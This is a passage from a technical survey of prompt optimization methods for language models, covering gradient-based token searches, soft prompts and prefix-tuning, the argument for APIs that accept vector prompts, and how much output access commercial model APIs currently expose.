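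Now the gradient search can start, with the sum of the label tokens' probabilities as $p(y \mid \text{prompt})$, the probability of label $y$. AutoPrompt takes a batch of training examples and computes the gradient of $\log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$ with respect to the embedding of one trigger token. It shortlists the $k$ tokens with the highest values of

$$e_w \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

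This is the HotFlip estimate with two changes. AutoPrompt maximizes a log probability instead of minimizing a loss, so the sign is reversed. It also leaves out $e_{\text{old}}$, which shifts every candidate's value by the same amount. In the worked example, the reversed gradient is (−2, 1), which gives A a value of 1.1, B 0.7 and the current token 0.1. A and B exceed the current token by 1.0 and 0.6, as before.

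AutoPrompt then puts each shortlisted token into the prompt and runs the model on a second batch of examples, which makes it less likely to choose a token merely because it suited the first batch. It keeps the token with the highest label probability and continues the search.

After each iteration, AutoPrompt also tests the current prompt on development data, which are examples set aside for this purpose. When the search ends, it returns the prompt that did best on those data at any point. For the sentiment task, Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens, sets of one, three and five label tokens, and three to six trigger tokens. Testing all 24 combinations took two days on eight graphics processors.

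### What AutoPrompt gained

Shin and colleagues tested sentiment classification on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Their handwritten prompt added "this movie was ___" to each sentence, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label tokens.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Training the model's weights on the task | 93.5% | 96.7% |

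The best prompt for RoBERTa was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) finds that prompts from more recent gradient searches also rely on tokens that are rare in ordinary text.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain over the handwritten prompt comes from the trigger tokens, because the handwritten prompt had one label token per label and AutoPrompt could use up to five. In separate tests, going from one to three label tokens raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the number of trigger tokens made little difference. With RoBERTa, AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompt by 6.2 points, so a handwritten prompt with better label tokens might have nearly matched it. With BERT, the lead was 19 points, which label tokens alone probably don't explain.

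Fact retrieval tests the triggers more cleanly because the label tokens are the answers. For each of the 41 LAMA relations, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test, using 80% for the search and 20% as development data. They did not allow proper nouns or answer tokens from the training facts as trigger tokens, because the search could otherwise have put common answers into the prompt.

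With seven trigger tokens, BERT got 43.3% of the LAMA facts right. The best single prompts that Jiang and colleagues found by mining and paraphrasing reached 34.1%, and their weighted combinations reached 39.6%. With five trigger tokens, BERT got 42.9%, and these shorter prompts beat the handwritten ones on 35 of the 41 relations. The table shows some of the largest changes and two relations for comparison.

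| Handwritten prompt | Training facts | Handwritten | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [S] is affiliated with the [O] religion | 445 | 0.6% | 59.8% | 75.3% |
| [S] plays [O] music | 1,000 | 0.8% | 16.8% | 55.4% |
| [S] is located in [O] (continents) | 1,000 | 25.4% | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| [S] was born in [O] | 1,000 | 21.1% | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| The official language of [S] is [O] | 311 | 54.6% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
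| [S] is the capital of [O] | 310 | 73.9% | 59.8% | 40.2% |

AutoPrompt gained most where the handwritten prompt was vague. "[S] is located in [O]" could be completed with a city or a country, and it gives BERT no indication that the answer should be a continent. "[S] was born in [O]" is already a natural way to state the fact, and the search found no better prompt.

On "[S] is the capital of [O]", accuracy fell from 73.9% to 40.2%. This relation had the fewest training facts, 310. About 250 were used for the search and 60 for the development data, so a poor prompt may have scored best by chance. But accuracy rose by 8 points on the relation for official languages, which had only one more fact, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

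The search procedure may also be part of the cause. AutoPrompt starts from mask tokens and changes one token at a time, so it may never reach "is the capital of", which needs several words in place at once. One of its prompts for this relation was "[S] boasts native territory traditionally called [O]". A simple safeguard would be to score the handwritten prompt on the development facts too, and keep it if it scores higher. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they selected from handwritten and mined prompts together.

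Shin and colleagues say the search is sometimes brittle. For the relation between people and their fields of work, it produced the prompt "[S] 1830 dissertation applying mathsucci [O]", with which RoBERTa got 0.2% of the facts right. They also found that when one answer dominates the training data, the resulting prompt often just makes that answer more likely. In early tests, neither handwritten nor automatic prompts did much better than chance at recognizing duplicate questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

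The conference version of the paper had a bug in its experiments with little training data. According to the corrected version, training the model's weights works better than AutoPrompt for sentiment analysis even when data are scarce. AutoPrompt can still do better at judging whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither, and it had the better average on that task with only ten examples. Training RoBERTa's weights failed completely in some runs, while AutoPrompt's results with RoBERTa were more stable.

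AutoPrompt is also the name of a different tool, released by Levi and colleagues in 2024, which revises prompts through written feedback and uses no gradients, according to *GREATERPROMPT* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025). Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt does need gradients. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework that brings many prompt searches together, lists its requirements as "token inputs and gradients", the same as for HotFlip. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the methods that do not work on closed models such as GPT-4o.

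### Gradients over reasoning

AutoPrompt's loss depends on a single token in the blank. That suits BERT, but newer models often do better on a hard question if they write out intermediate steps first. A prompt that makes the right answer likely as the next token may not lead to good reasoning. *GREATER* (Das, Kamoi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the gradient search to models that reason before answering. Its method, GReaTer, works through the prompt one position at a time, then starts again from the beginning.

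GReaTer takes the candidates for each position from the language model's own predictions. It gives the model a sample question followed by the part of the prompt before that position, and records the ten most probable next tokens. It does this for five questions and keeps only the tokens that appear in all five lists. This leaves at most ten candidates, all plausible continuations, whereas AutoPrompt ranks the entire vocabulary and so readily picks strange tokens.

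The model then answers the training questions with the current prompt $p$, writing out its reasoning $r$. GReaTer adds a fixed phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads off the probabilities for the answer $y$ to question $x$. The loss is

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x, p, r, \text{phrase}) + 0.2 \times \text{perplexity}(p)$$

Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the prompt's wording, so the second term favours natural text. A backward pass through the whole sequence gives the gradient for each candidate token. GReaTer takes the three candidates with the best estimates, tests each with forward passes on the training questions, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Das and colleagues ran 105 such steps for each task.

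This gradient measures how a different prompt token would change the answer that follows the reasoning $r$ the model has already written, but not how the token would change the reasoning itself. Even so, when Das and colleagues left the reasoning out and kept everything else the same, accuracy dropped clearly on both tasks they tried.

They tested GReaTer on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table compares it with the standard prompt "Let's think step by step" and with the best of four other methods on each test. Those methods use a language model to write or revise the prompt, which here was the same small model being tested. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks, and FOLIO tests logic.

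| Model and test | "Step by step" | Best other method | GReaTer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | 79.6% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Llama, BBH | 62.2% | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama, FOLIO | 58.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemma, BBH | 71.7% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma, FOLIO | 65.0% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

The results on BBH are the most convincing, since they cover 21 tasks with 100 test questions each. FOLIO has only 203 questions, so a difference of two points is about four questions. On five BBH tasks, GReaTer's prompts also beat prompts that the much larger GPT-4 had produced for earlier papers. Llama averaged 71.6% with GReaTer's prompts and 62.8% with the best set of GPT-4 prompts. But nobody had tuned the GPT-4 prompts to Llama or Gemma, so GReaTer had an advantage.

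Das and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt on two of the BBH tasks. With Llama, AutoPrompt reached 51% on recommending films, compared with 56% for GReaTer, and 38% on tracking objects as people swap them, compared with 70%. The second task requires following a series of steps, so it makes sense that a loss that includes the reasoning helps more there. With 100 questions per task, the five-point difference on film recommendations could easily be chance.

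On some tasks the winning prompt contains a useful hint. For counting objects, it was "Use only addition. Add think step by step. Finally give the actual correct answer." Llama got 90% right with it, compared with 67% for "Let's think step by step" in the figures Zheng and colleagues report. Other winners are harder to explain. Starting from the deliberately misleading prompt "Use no thinking just feeling," the search found a prompt that asked for a one-line explanation and forbade "chatty chat". It scored 55% on film recommendations, compared with 56% for the prompt found from the normal start.

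On GSM8K, the search changed the prompt very little. Every run began with a prompt that asked for "proper logical reasoning", step-by-step thinking and then the correct answer. Llama's final prompt replaces "proper logical" with "your knowledge" and drops a comma. The main comparison is with "Let's think step by step", so some of the three-point gain may come from the starting prompt rather than the search.

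GReaTer took about 5 hours on the film task, compared with about 14 for TextGrad, which uses written feedback. But GReaTer needs enough memory for a backward pass through the model, and Das and colleagues used two large graphics processors for models of 8 and 9 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues later built GReaTer into a toolkit that uses gradients for small models on the user's own machine and written feedback for large models behind an API. The toolkit also lets users replace the standard loss, because the team found that it did not suit every task. The replacement must be differentiable so that a backward pass can run through it, which rules out plain accuracy.

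### Sampling instead of always taking the best

AutoPrompt always keeps the best token on its shortlist. Such a search can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even when changing two or three tokens together would. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses the same gradients but sometimes accepts a worse prompt to reach a better one later.

They give each prompt $p$ an energy, which plays the role of the loss:

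$$U(p) = -\log P(p) - \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid p, x_i)$$

The first term is low when the language model considers the prompt fluent, and the second is low when the prompt makes the correct outputs likely. BayesPO goes through the positions in random order and draws a replacement token at random, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\, g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) - \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\, \lVert e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} \rVert_p^p\right]$$

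where $g$ is now the gradient of the energy, and the $p$ beside the double bars sets how to measure distance. The first part is the HotFlip estimate again. The second makes distant tokens less likely, and the number $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

In the worked example, this penalty can correct the ranking. Without it, the exponent is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With ordinary squared distance and $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty subtracts 0.40 from A and 0.17 from B, leaving 0.10 and 0.13. B is now slightly more likely to be proposed, because the estimate for A depended on a longer step. A different $\alpha$ could leave A ahead, so BayesPO still has to check each proposal.

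For this check, BayesPO computes the true energy of the new prompt. Apart from a correction for swaps that are easier to propose in one direction than the other, it always accepts a prompt with lower energy, and accepts a rise of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, which is 61% for a rise of 0.5. BayesPO also runs several searches in parallel, each of which divides the energy by a different "temperature". At temperature 2, the same rise has a 78% chance of acceptance, so hotter searches explore more widely. Searches at neighbouring temperatures may occasionally exchange prompts, which lets a good prompt reach the search at temperature 1.

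In one test, the prompt had to lead Qwen2.5-7B to the correct next line of a poem. A single search stayed stuck near a wrong line, while the group of searches found the right one. With a much smaller model and only four examples of English sentences translated into classical Chinese, the best of ten searches from random starting points produced a readable instruction that means, in English, "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." So the search can find readable prompts without starting from a handwritten one, at least on an easy task, because its energy rewards fluency.

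Zhou and Ou's main experiment started from instructions that a language model had written after seeing examples of 24 simple tasks. BayesPO raised average accuracy on these tasks from 60.0% to 63.2%, with the largest gains where the original instruction had misdescribed the task. On some tasks, accuracy fell even as the energy kept going down, because the prompt had adapted to the very few examples used in the search. A better search does not fix this and may make it worse, since it is better at finding prompts that fit those few examples. BayesPO is also slow because it needs a new gradient for every proposed swap in each of its parallel searches.

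## Prompts made of vectors instead of words

The searches of Shin and colleagues and their successors always land on real tokens, so every change is a jump from one embedding to another. A soft prompt removes this restriction. It is a short list of vectors, each as long as an embedding, placed in front of the embedded input. Gradient descent can move these vectors anywhere, and nothing forces them back to real tokens. If $P$ is the prompt and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $P$, one step of training is

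$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma g$$

where the learning rate $\gamma$ sets how far the vectors move.

In the worked example, the current token's embedding was (0.2, 0.5), the loss 1.5 and the gradient (2, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the vector moves to (0.0, 0.6), where the first-order estimate of the loss is 1.0. This estimate should be more accurate than those for candidates A and B, because the step is only 0.22 long. No token has the embedding (0.0, 0.6), but the model can process it like any other vector. The next step starts from this vector, with a new gradient.

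Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors are token embeddings. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore fits the training examples at least as well as the best hard prompt of that length. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use this by starting training from the embeddings of a hard prompt that a person or a search has already found.

### Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning

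Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used the simplest form of soft prompt with T5, a family of Google models that take in text and write text. For each task, they put up to 150 vectors before the embedded input, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained the vectors on labelled examples for 30,000 steps. In the largest T5, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480, compared with the model's 11 billion weights.

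*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) had introduced a more elaborate method a few months earlier. In each layer, a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every position in the text. The key determines how much weight the position gets when the model processes other positions, and the value is the information the position passes on to them. Prefix-tuning adds a few positions that don't correspond to any text and trains their keys and values in every layer.

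This takes more numbers per position. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per position, so one added position needs 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Five positions need about 250,000 numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model's weights, which is the figure Li and Liang give for two of their tasks. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller set of numbers together with a large neural network that turned them into the prefix, and kept only the finished prefix.

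The main test of prefix-tuning was turning tables of facts into sentences. On restaurant descriptions, GPT-2 Medium with a prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 68.2 after training all its weights. Prefix-tuning also did better on average when there were only 50 to 500 training examples. On summaries of news articles, it did slightly worse than full training, even with a larger prefix.

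When Li and Liang trained vectors at the input only, as in prompt tuning, the restaurant score dropped to 62.2 at best. They concluded that such vectors are not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on model size. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning trailed full training on the smaller T5 models but matched it on the largest. With the largest model, even a single vector worked well, and the starting values made no difference. Smaller models did best when the vectors started from the embeddings of the answer labels. A mid-sized T5 model with a tuned prompt also beat GPT-3 with handwritten prompts, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger.

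Before tuning any prompts, Lester and colleagues trained each released T5 model for up to 100,000 further steps to continue ordinary text. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, using special marker tokens, and on many tasks the mid-sized models without the extra training never learned to give a valid answer from a soft prompt alone. This had to be done only once per model, because all the tasks could then share it.

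Leaving the weights unchanged may also help on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia, the largest T5 scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks when only the prompt was tuned and 54.3 when all its weights were trained. On five other collections of questions, the difference was under two points in either direction.

### Soft prompts today

People who adapt open models now mostly use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared it with soft prompts on Llama 3 8B across 27 datasets. LoRA averaged 80.1, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix-tuning 45.9. The untuned model's scores average about 57, so both kinds of soft prompt lowered the average.

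This probably makes soft prompts look weaker than they are. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, while Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, though with a different optimizer. The prompts in the newer test started as 100 random tokens and may not have moved far from them. As Belanec and colleagues acknowledge, soft prompts need more careful tuning for each dataset, which is a reason to prefer LoRA. Another reason, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), is that prompt and prefix methods usually do not directly adapt the layers that many researchers believe store facts.

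A newer use of prefix-tuning is to replace long documents. *Cartridges* (2025) describes prefixes that let a model answer questions about a text without the text in its context. One prefix replaced a 484,000-token textbook on the language Kalamang. The prefix did better here than a LoRA version. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), training makes the model's predictions with the prefix resemble its predictions with the document, and the prefix takes up 10 to 100 times less space.

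Researchers still train soft prompts for classification. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) applies them to language models that grade text, to bring the grades closer to those of human annotators. The detector in *SPADE* (2026) uses two soft prompts, one for human-written and one for AI-generated text, and checks which better explains a new text.

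### Why a text API cannot take a soft prompt

A customer who sends text to an API can only select rows from the model's fixed table of embeddings. The vectors in a trained soft prompt are almost never rows in that table, so no string of text will produce them.

This obstacle is separate from the lack of gradients. Even if the provider trained a soft prompt and gave the customer its vectors, the customer could not send them through a text-only API. An API that accepted vectors but returned no gradients would let customers use soft prompts, and train them by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs.

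The restriction comes from the interface, since the model can process vectors that match no token. vLLM is a program that runs open models on a user's own server, and *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a part of its manual, explains how to send such vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in the company's server software.

A soft prompt trained on an open model is normally useless in another model, because models differ in the length of their embeddings and in what each direction means. Any language model can at least take a hard prompt as input, since it is text.

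### Getting back to real tokens

An obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Lester and colleagues looked up the nearest tokens to interpret their prompts. A vector's five nearest tokens were often similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and the answer labels often appeared among the nearest tokens. But the prompts as a whole were not readable. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier research also found that this replacement badly hurts performance. Training had optimized the vectors without testing whether the nearest tokens also worked well.

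Wen and colleagues therefore brought the tokens into the training itself. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and repeats three steps:

1. Snap each vector in the copy to the nearest token embedding, which gives a hard prompt.
2. Run the model with this hard prompt and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous copy, leaving it unsnapped.

At the end, PEZ snaps the copy one last time and returns the tokens.

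The worked example shows why the continuous copy matters. A simpler method might snap the prompt itself to the nearest embedding after every step. It would move from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.0, 0.6), where the original token's embedding is still the nearest, and snap back to (0.2, 0.5). With the same gradient, it would repeat this forever. PEZ keeps its copy at (0.0, 0.6), so small steps can add up. The hard prompt hasn't changed, so the gradient is again (2, −1), and the copy moves to (−0.2, 0.7). Now the nearest embedding is candidate B's, at a distance of 0.36, compared with 0.45 for both A and the original token. PEZ switches to B, which lowers the true loss from 1.5 to 1.0.

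Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. PEZ needs less compute than AutoPrompt because it doesn't test a shortlist, but it also never checks that a swap has helped.

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ with GPT-2 Large on two sentiment tasks, SST-2 and Amazon reviews, and on AG News, where the model sorts news reports into four topics. The prompts had ten tokens. One version of PEZ added a small term to the loss to favour fluent text.

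| Method | SST-2 | Amazon | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPrompt, simplified | 87.6% | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 87.7% | 77.1% |
| PEZ with fluency term | 88.1% | 87.8% | 76.9% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 94.7% | 92.8% |

PEZ beat the other hard-prompt methods by about 2.5 points on AG News and roughly tied with them on sentiment. However, the comparison used a simplified version of AutoPrompt, which snaps after every gradient step, like the method that got stuck in the example, and doesn't re-score a shortlist as the original does. FluentPrompt works similarly to the simplified version but adds random noise and a fluency term.

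The gap between hard and soft prompts, almost 16 points on AG News, is much larger than the differences among the hard ones. Some of that gap may come from imperfect searches, because nobody knows how good the best ten-token prompt is. The fluency term did not make the prompts readable, and one for SST-2 began "negative vibeThis immatureollywood".

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for 539 varied tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a second copy of Llama to take in a soft prompt and write out the instructions for its task. For new tasks, they generated ten translations of each soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the training examples.

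The translations were fluent, and they worked at least as well on the closed model GPT-4o-mini as on Llama. But on Llama they scored only 0.22 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.7 for the soft prompts. The original human-written instructions did only slightly better than the translations, so poor translation is not the main reason for the gap. Soft prompts trained on hundreds of examples probably learn details that the instructions leave out, such as the exact form of the answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe the task and had no examples of how to solve it.

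### The proposal to accept vectors

Since so much is lost in converting vectors back to text, providers could let customers send the vectors themselves. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Salesforce, argues that APIs should accept a fixed number of vectors alongside the text, while providers keep weights, gradients and internal calculations private.

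The case for vector prompts starts with companies that build products on someone else's model. They often improve a text prompt by adding instructions and examples whenever something goes wrong, so the prompt grows long, costs more to run and becomes hard to maintain. Training the model's weights avoids this, but each new task then needs its own training and deployment. A prompt made of a few dozen vectors would be short, and one copy of the model could serve many tasks.

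For evidence, Yang and colleagues trained prompts for Llama 3 8B on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, with increasing amounts of data. A text prompt revised by TextGrad improved at first and then levelled off, while a soft prompt kept improving. In the two layers they examined, the input's tokens attended broadly to the soft prompt's 32 trained vectors but only sparsely to the text prompt.

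That result comes from one model and one task. The soft prompt was trained with gradients and the text prompt with written feedback, so the better training method could explain the difference. The figures from Wen and colleagues are more helpful because both kinds of prompt used gradients. With two labelled news reports per topic, PEZ reached 70.9% and a soft prompt 74.9%. With the full training data, PEZ reached 76.9% and a soft prompt 92.8%. The prompts differed in length and position between the two tests, but the pattern supports the claim that vectors make better use of extra data. The attention patterns are weaker evidence, since a model can draw heavily on a vector without giving better answers.

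One objection Yang and colleagues answer is that text prompts already work. They reply that text suits occasional changes but not frequent, systematic ones. Another objection is that the advantage of vectors comes from gradient training, which API customers can't do. They reply that what an API accepts is a separate matter from how people find good inputs for it. That is true, but customers would benefit only if they could find good vectors, and Yang and colleagues concede that existing gradient-free methods generally do worse.

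The third objection is that vectors would make it easier to extract private information from a model. Yang and colleagues reply that an attacker would still see only outputs, under the same limits on queries, so the maximum amount of information that could leak would be the same. They accept that vectors might make the search for it more efficient and that they have no formal proof. A more efficient search could extract more information from the same number of queries. Vectors also let people give a model inputs that no text could produce, and a provider that has tested its safeguards only on text would not know how well they work on such inputs.

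Yang and colleagues do not discuss a more mundane risk. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a fault in how vLLM loaded vectors from users. A malformed file could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. According to GitLab's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), the first fix only switched the feature off by default, so anyone who switched it on still risked a crash. The fault was in the loading code, which programmers can repair, but vLLM's manual still advises enabling vector inputs only for trusted users.

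Yang and colleagues also don't discuss compatibility. Each vector has to be the same length as the model's embeddings, and NVIDIA lists access to the model's embedding layer, or a compatible one, as a requirement. If a provider kept its embeddings private, customers would have to start training from random vectors, which worked worse than real embeddings on all but the largest T5. Whenever the provider replaced the model, customers would probably have to retrain their soft prompts, whereas they could at least try their old text prompts on the new model.

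## What an API withholds and what that rules out

A customer who wants to train a soft prompt through a text API can neither send vectors nor get gradients back. Other searches need only one of these abilities, or neither, so whether a search can run on a closed model depends on what the model's owner provides.

### Levels of access

Users can have six kinds of access to a model, listed here from most to least:

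1. The weights. Anyone who has them, and hardware that can run the model, can compute everything further down the list.
2. Gradients at the input. The owner would run the backward pass and send back the result.
3. Vector inputs, which let the user send vectors that match no token.
4. Full output scores, meaning the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
5. Top-k log probabilities, which cover only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position.
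6. Sampled text, the tokens that the model picked.

Researchers call access white-box when users have weights and gradients, grey-box when they get some internal numbers such as log probabilities, and black-box when they get only text.

The order is approximate. An owner could return gradients while accepting only text, which would be enough for AutoPrompt but not for a soft prompt. A fine-tuning service doesn't fit the order. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. Training involves many backward passes, but the customer sees only the finished copy's output.

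The table shows the least access that each search needs.

| Search | The user sends | The user gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases, keeping the most accurate | Text | Sampled text |
| Rewriting by a language model | Text | Sampled text |
| Paraphrases with learned weights | Text | Log probabilities, ideally for every token |
| Hill climbing with BERT's predictions | Text | Full output scores |
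| AutoPrompt | Text | Gradients and the label tokens' probabilities |
| GReaTer | Text | Gradients, likely next tokens and the answer's log probability |
| BayesPO | Text | Gradients and log probabilities |
| PEZ | Text | Gradients |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors | Gradients |
| Prefix-tuning | Keys and values for every layer | Gradients for those keys and values |

Some methods need slightly more access than the table shows. AutoPrompt, GReaTer, BayesPO and PEZ also need the model's token embeddings, because they compare other vectors with them. AutoPrompt also uses the vector the model computes at the blank when it chooses label tokens automatically.

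### From full scores to sampled text

A list of the top 20 log probabilities still gives the searcher the exact loss whenever that loss is below $\ln 21$, or about 3.04. If a token is missing from the list, at least 20 others are at least as probable, so its own probability $p$ satisfies $21p \le 1$ and can't exceed 4.8%. Tokens below 4.8% may be missing, so a prompt could raise the probability of the right answer from 0.01% to 1%, cutting the loss from 9.2 to 4.6, without the searcher seeing any sign of it.

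Going from log probabilities to sampled text costs much more. With the DirectX prompts, BERT gave Microsoft a probability of 11% after "DirectX is created by" and 17% before "released the DirectX", and one query per prompt was enough to find this out. Suppose an API returned only a word drawn at random according to these probabilities. The searcher would have to repeat each query $n$ times and count how often Microsoft came up. For the gap of 6 points to be twice its standard error, the searcher needs

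$$n \approx \frac{4\,(0.11 \times 0.89 + 0.17 \times 0.83)}{0.06^2} \approx 270$$

repeats of each prompt. Microsoft's log probabilities under "developed" and "created" differ by only 0.02, and detecting that difference would take about 160,000 repeats of each. In practice a searcher would rather spend the queries on different examples, but small improvements would still disappear in the noise.

Two settings can help. The first is the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable token, so one query shows the top answer. The second is a bias that the customer adds to chosen scores. In sentiment classification, adding 100 to the scores of both "good" and "bad" practically excludes all other tokens, so every answer counts towards one label or the other, however the model would otherwise have phrased it.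 The odds between the two remain $e^{s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}}$, because both scores rise by the same amount.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents one of the company's main interfaces. Customers can send text, images, audio and files, but not vectors. They can ask for the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position, request up to 128 answers to the same input, and add a bias of −100 to 100 to any token's score. The available options depend on the model.

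The strongest models give API users the least information and control. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities and has a fixed temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove the log probability and temperature settings from their requests to any model in the family unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't.

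This is still more than OpenAI offered for some earlier models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another customer, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Anthropic lets customers use its Claude models through programs written for OpenAI's interface. This route ignores requests for log probabilities and token biases rather than rejecting them, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. A search program written for OpenAI's models would therefore run without an error but receive an empty field where it expected scores. Each request returns one answer, and on Claude 4.7 and later models the temperature stays at 1. Anthropic directs customers to its own interface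 for several features missing here, such as prompt caching, but doesn't list log probabilities among them, which suggests that they are unavailable there too.

Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, and promoted them for uses such as classification with a measure of confidence. A customer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two preview versions of Gemini 3 had stopped supporting them overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as intended and that no Gemini 3 model returns log probabilities any more. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a customer in the other thread had reported losing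 them on version 2.5 as well.

| Models | Log probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None |
| Gemini 3 models | None |

If an API returns log probabilities only when the model answers without reasoning, they have limited value for prompt search. The searcher would be choosing a prompt for a model that answers immediately, and GReaTer's results suggest that omitting the reasoning leads to worse prompts.

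Adding log probabilities to the final answers of reasoning models would only partly solve this. If $r$ is the reasoning that the model writes before its answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that the searcher wants is an average over all possible reasoning:

$$P(y \mid x, p) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, p)\; P(y \mid x, p, r)$$

A single response would give only $P(y \mid x, p, r)$ for one $r$. By the end of its reasoning a model has often settled on an answer, so this probability will tend to be close to 0 or 1 and add little to the answer itself. The customer often can't read $r$ either. Anthropic omits Claude's reasoning from responses on the compatible route and offers a summary of it through its own interface.

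OpenAI is also removing fine-tuning from its API. It closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model.

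### Why providers restrict outputs

The companies say little about their reasons. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't explain why log probabilities are tied to reasoning, and its notice about fine-tuning gives no reasons either.

In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why Gemini's newer Interactions API had no setting for log probabilities. Google replied on the forum that it had simplified the interface to return a single best answer, without alternative candidates. This explains the missing alternatives better than the missing log probabilities, since an interface can return one answer together with its probability. The choice matters more now that Google has made this interface the default. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the old interface still works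 but won't get new agent features.

Providers also restrict their APIs to protect secrets. Researchers found that detailed outputs could reveal some technical details of closed models, and providers responded by returning less. These restrictions also hinder prompt search, which uses the same numbers for a different purpose.

### Can a gradient search run on an API?

The argument that it can't has three premises:

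1. A token-gradient search, such as AutoPrompt, needs the gradient of the loss at the prompt's tokens.
2. Computing this gradient takes either the model's weights or a provider that runs the backward pass and returns the result.
3. The APIs of closed models offer neither.

If all three are true, a customer can't run such a search directly on GPT-6 Astra.

The first premise holds by definition, because these methods use the gradient to decide which tokens to try. It doesn't cover other ways of finding the same prompt. A different search might find AutoPrompt's "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" by trial and error, though it would need a lot of luck or many queries.

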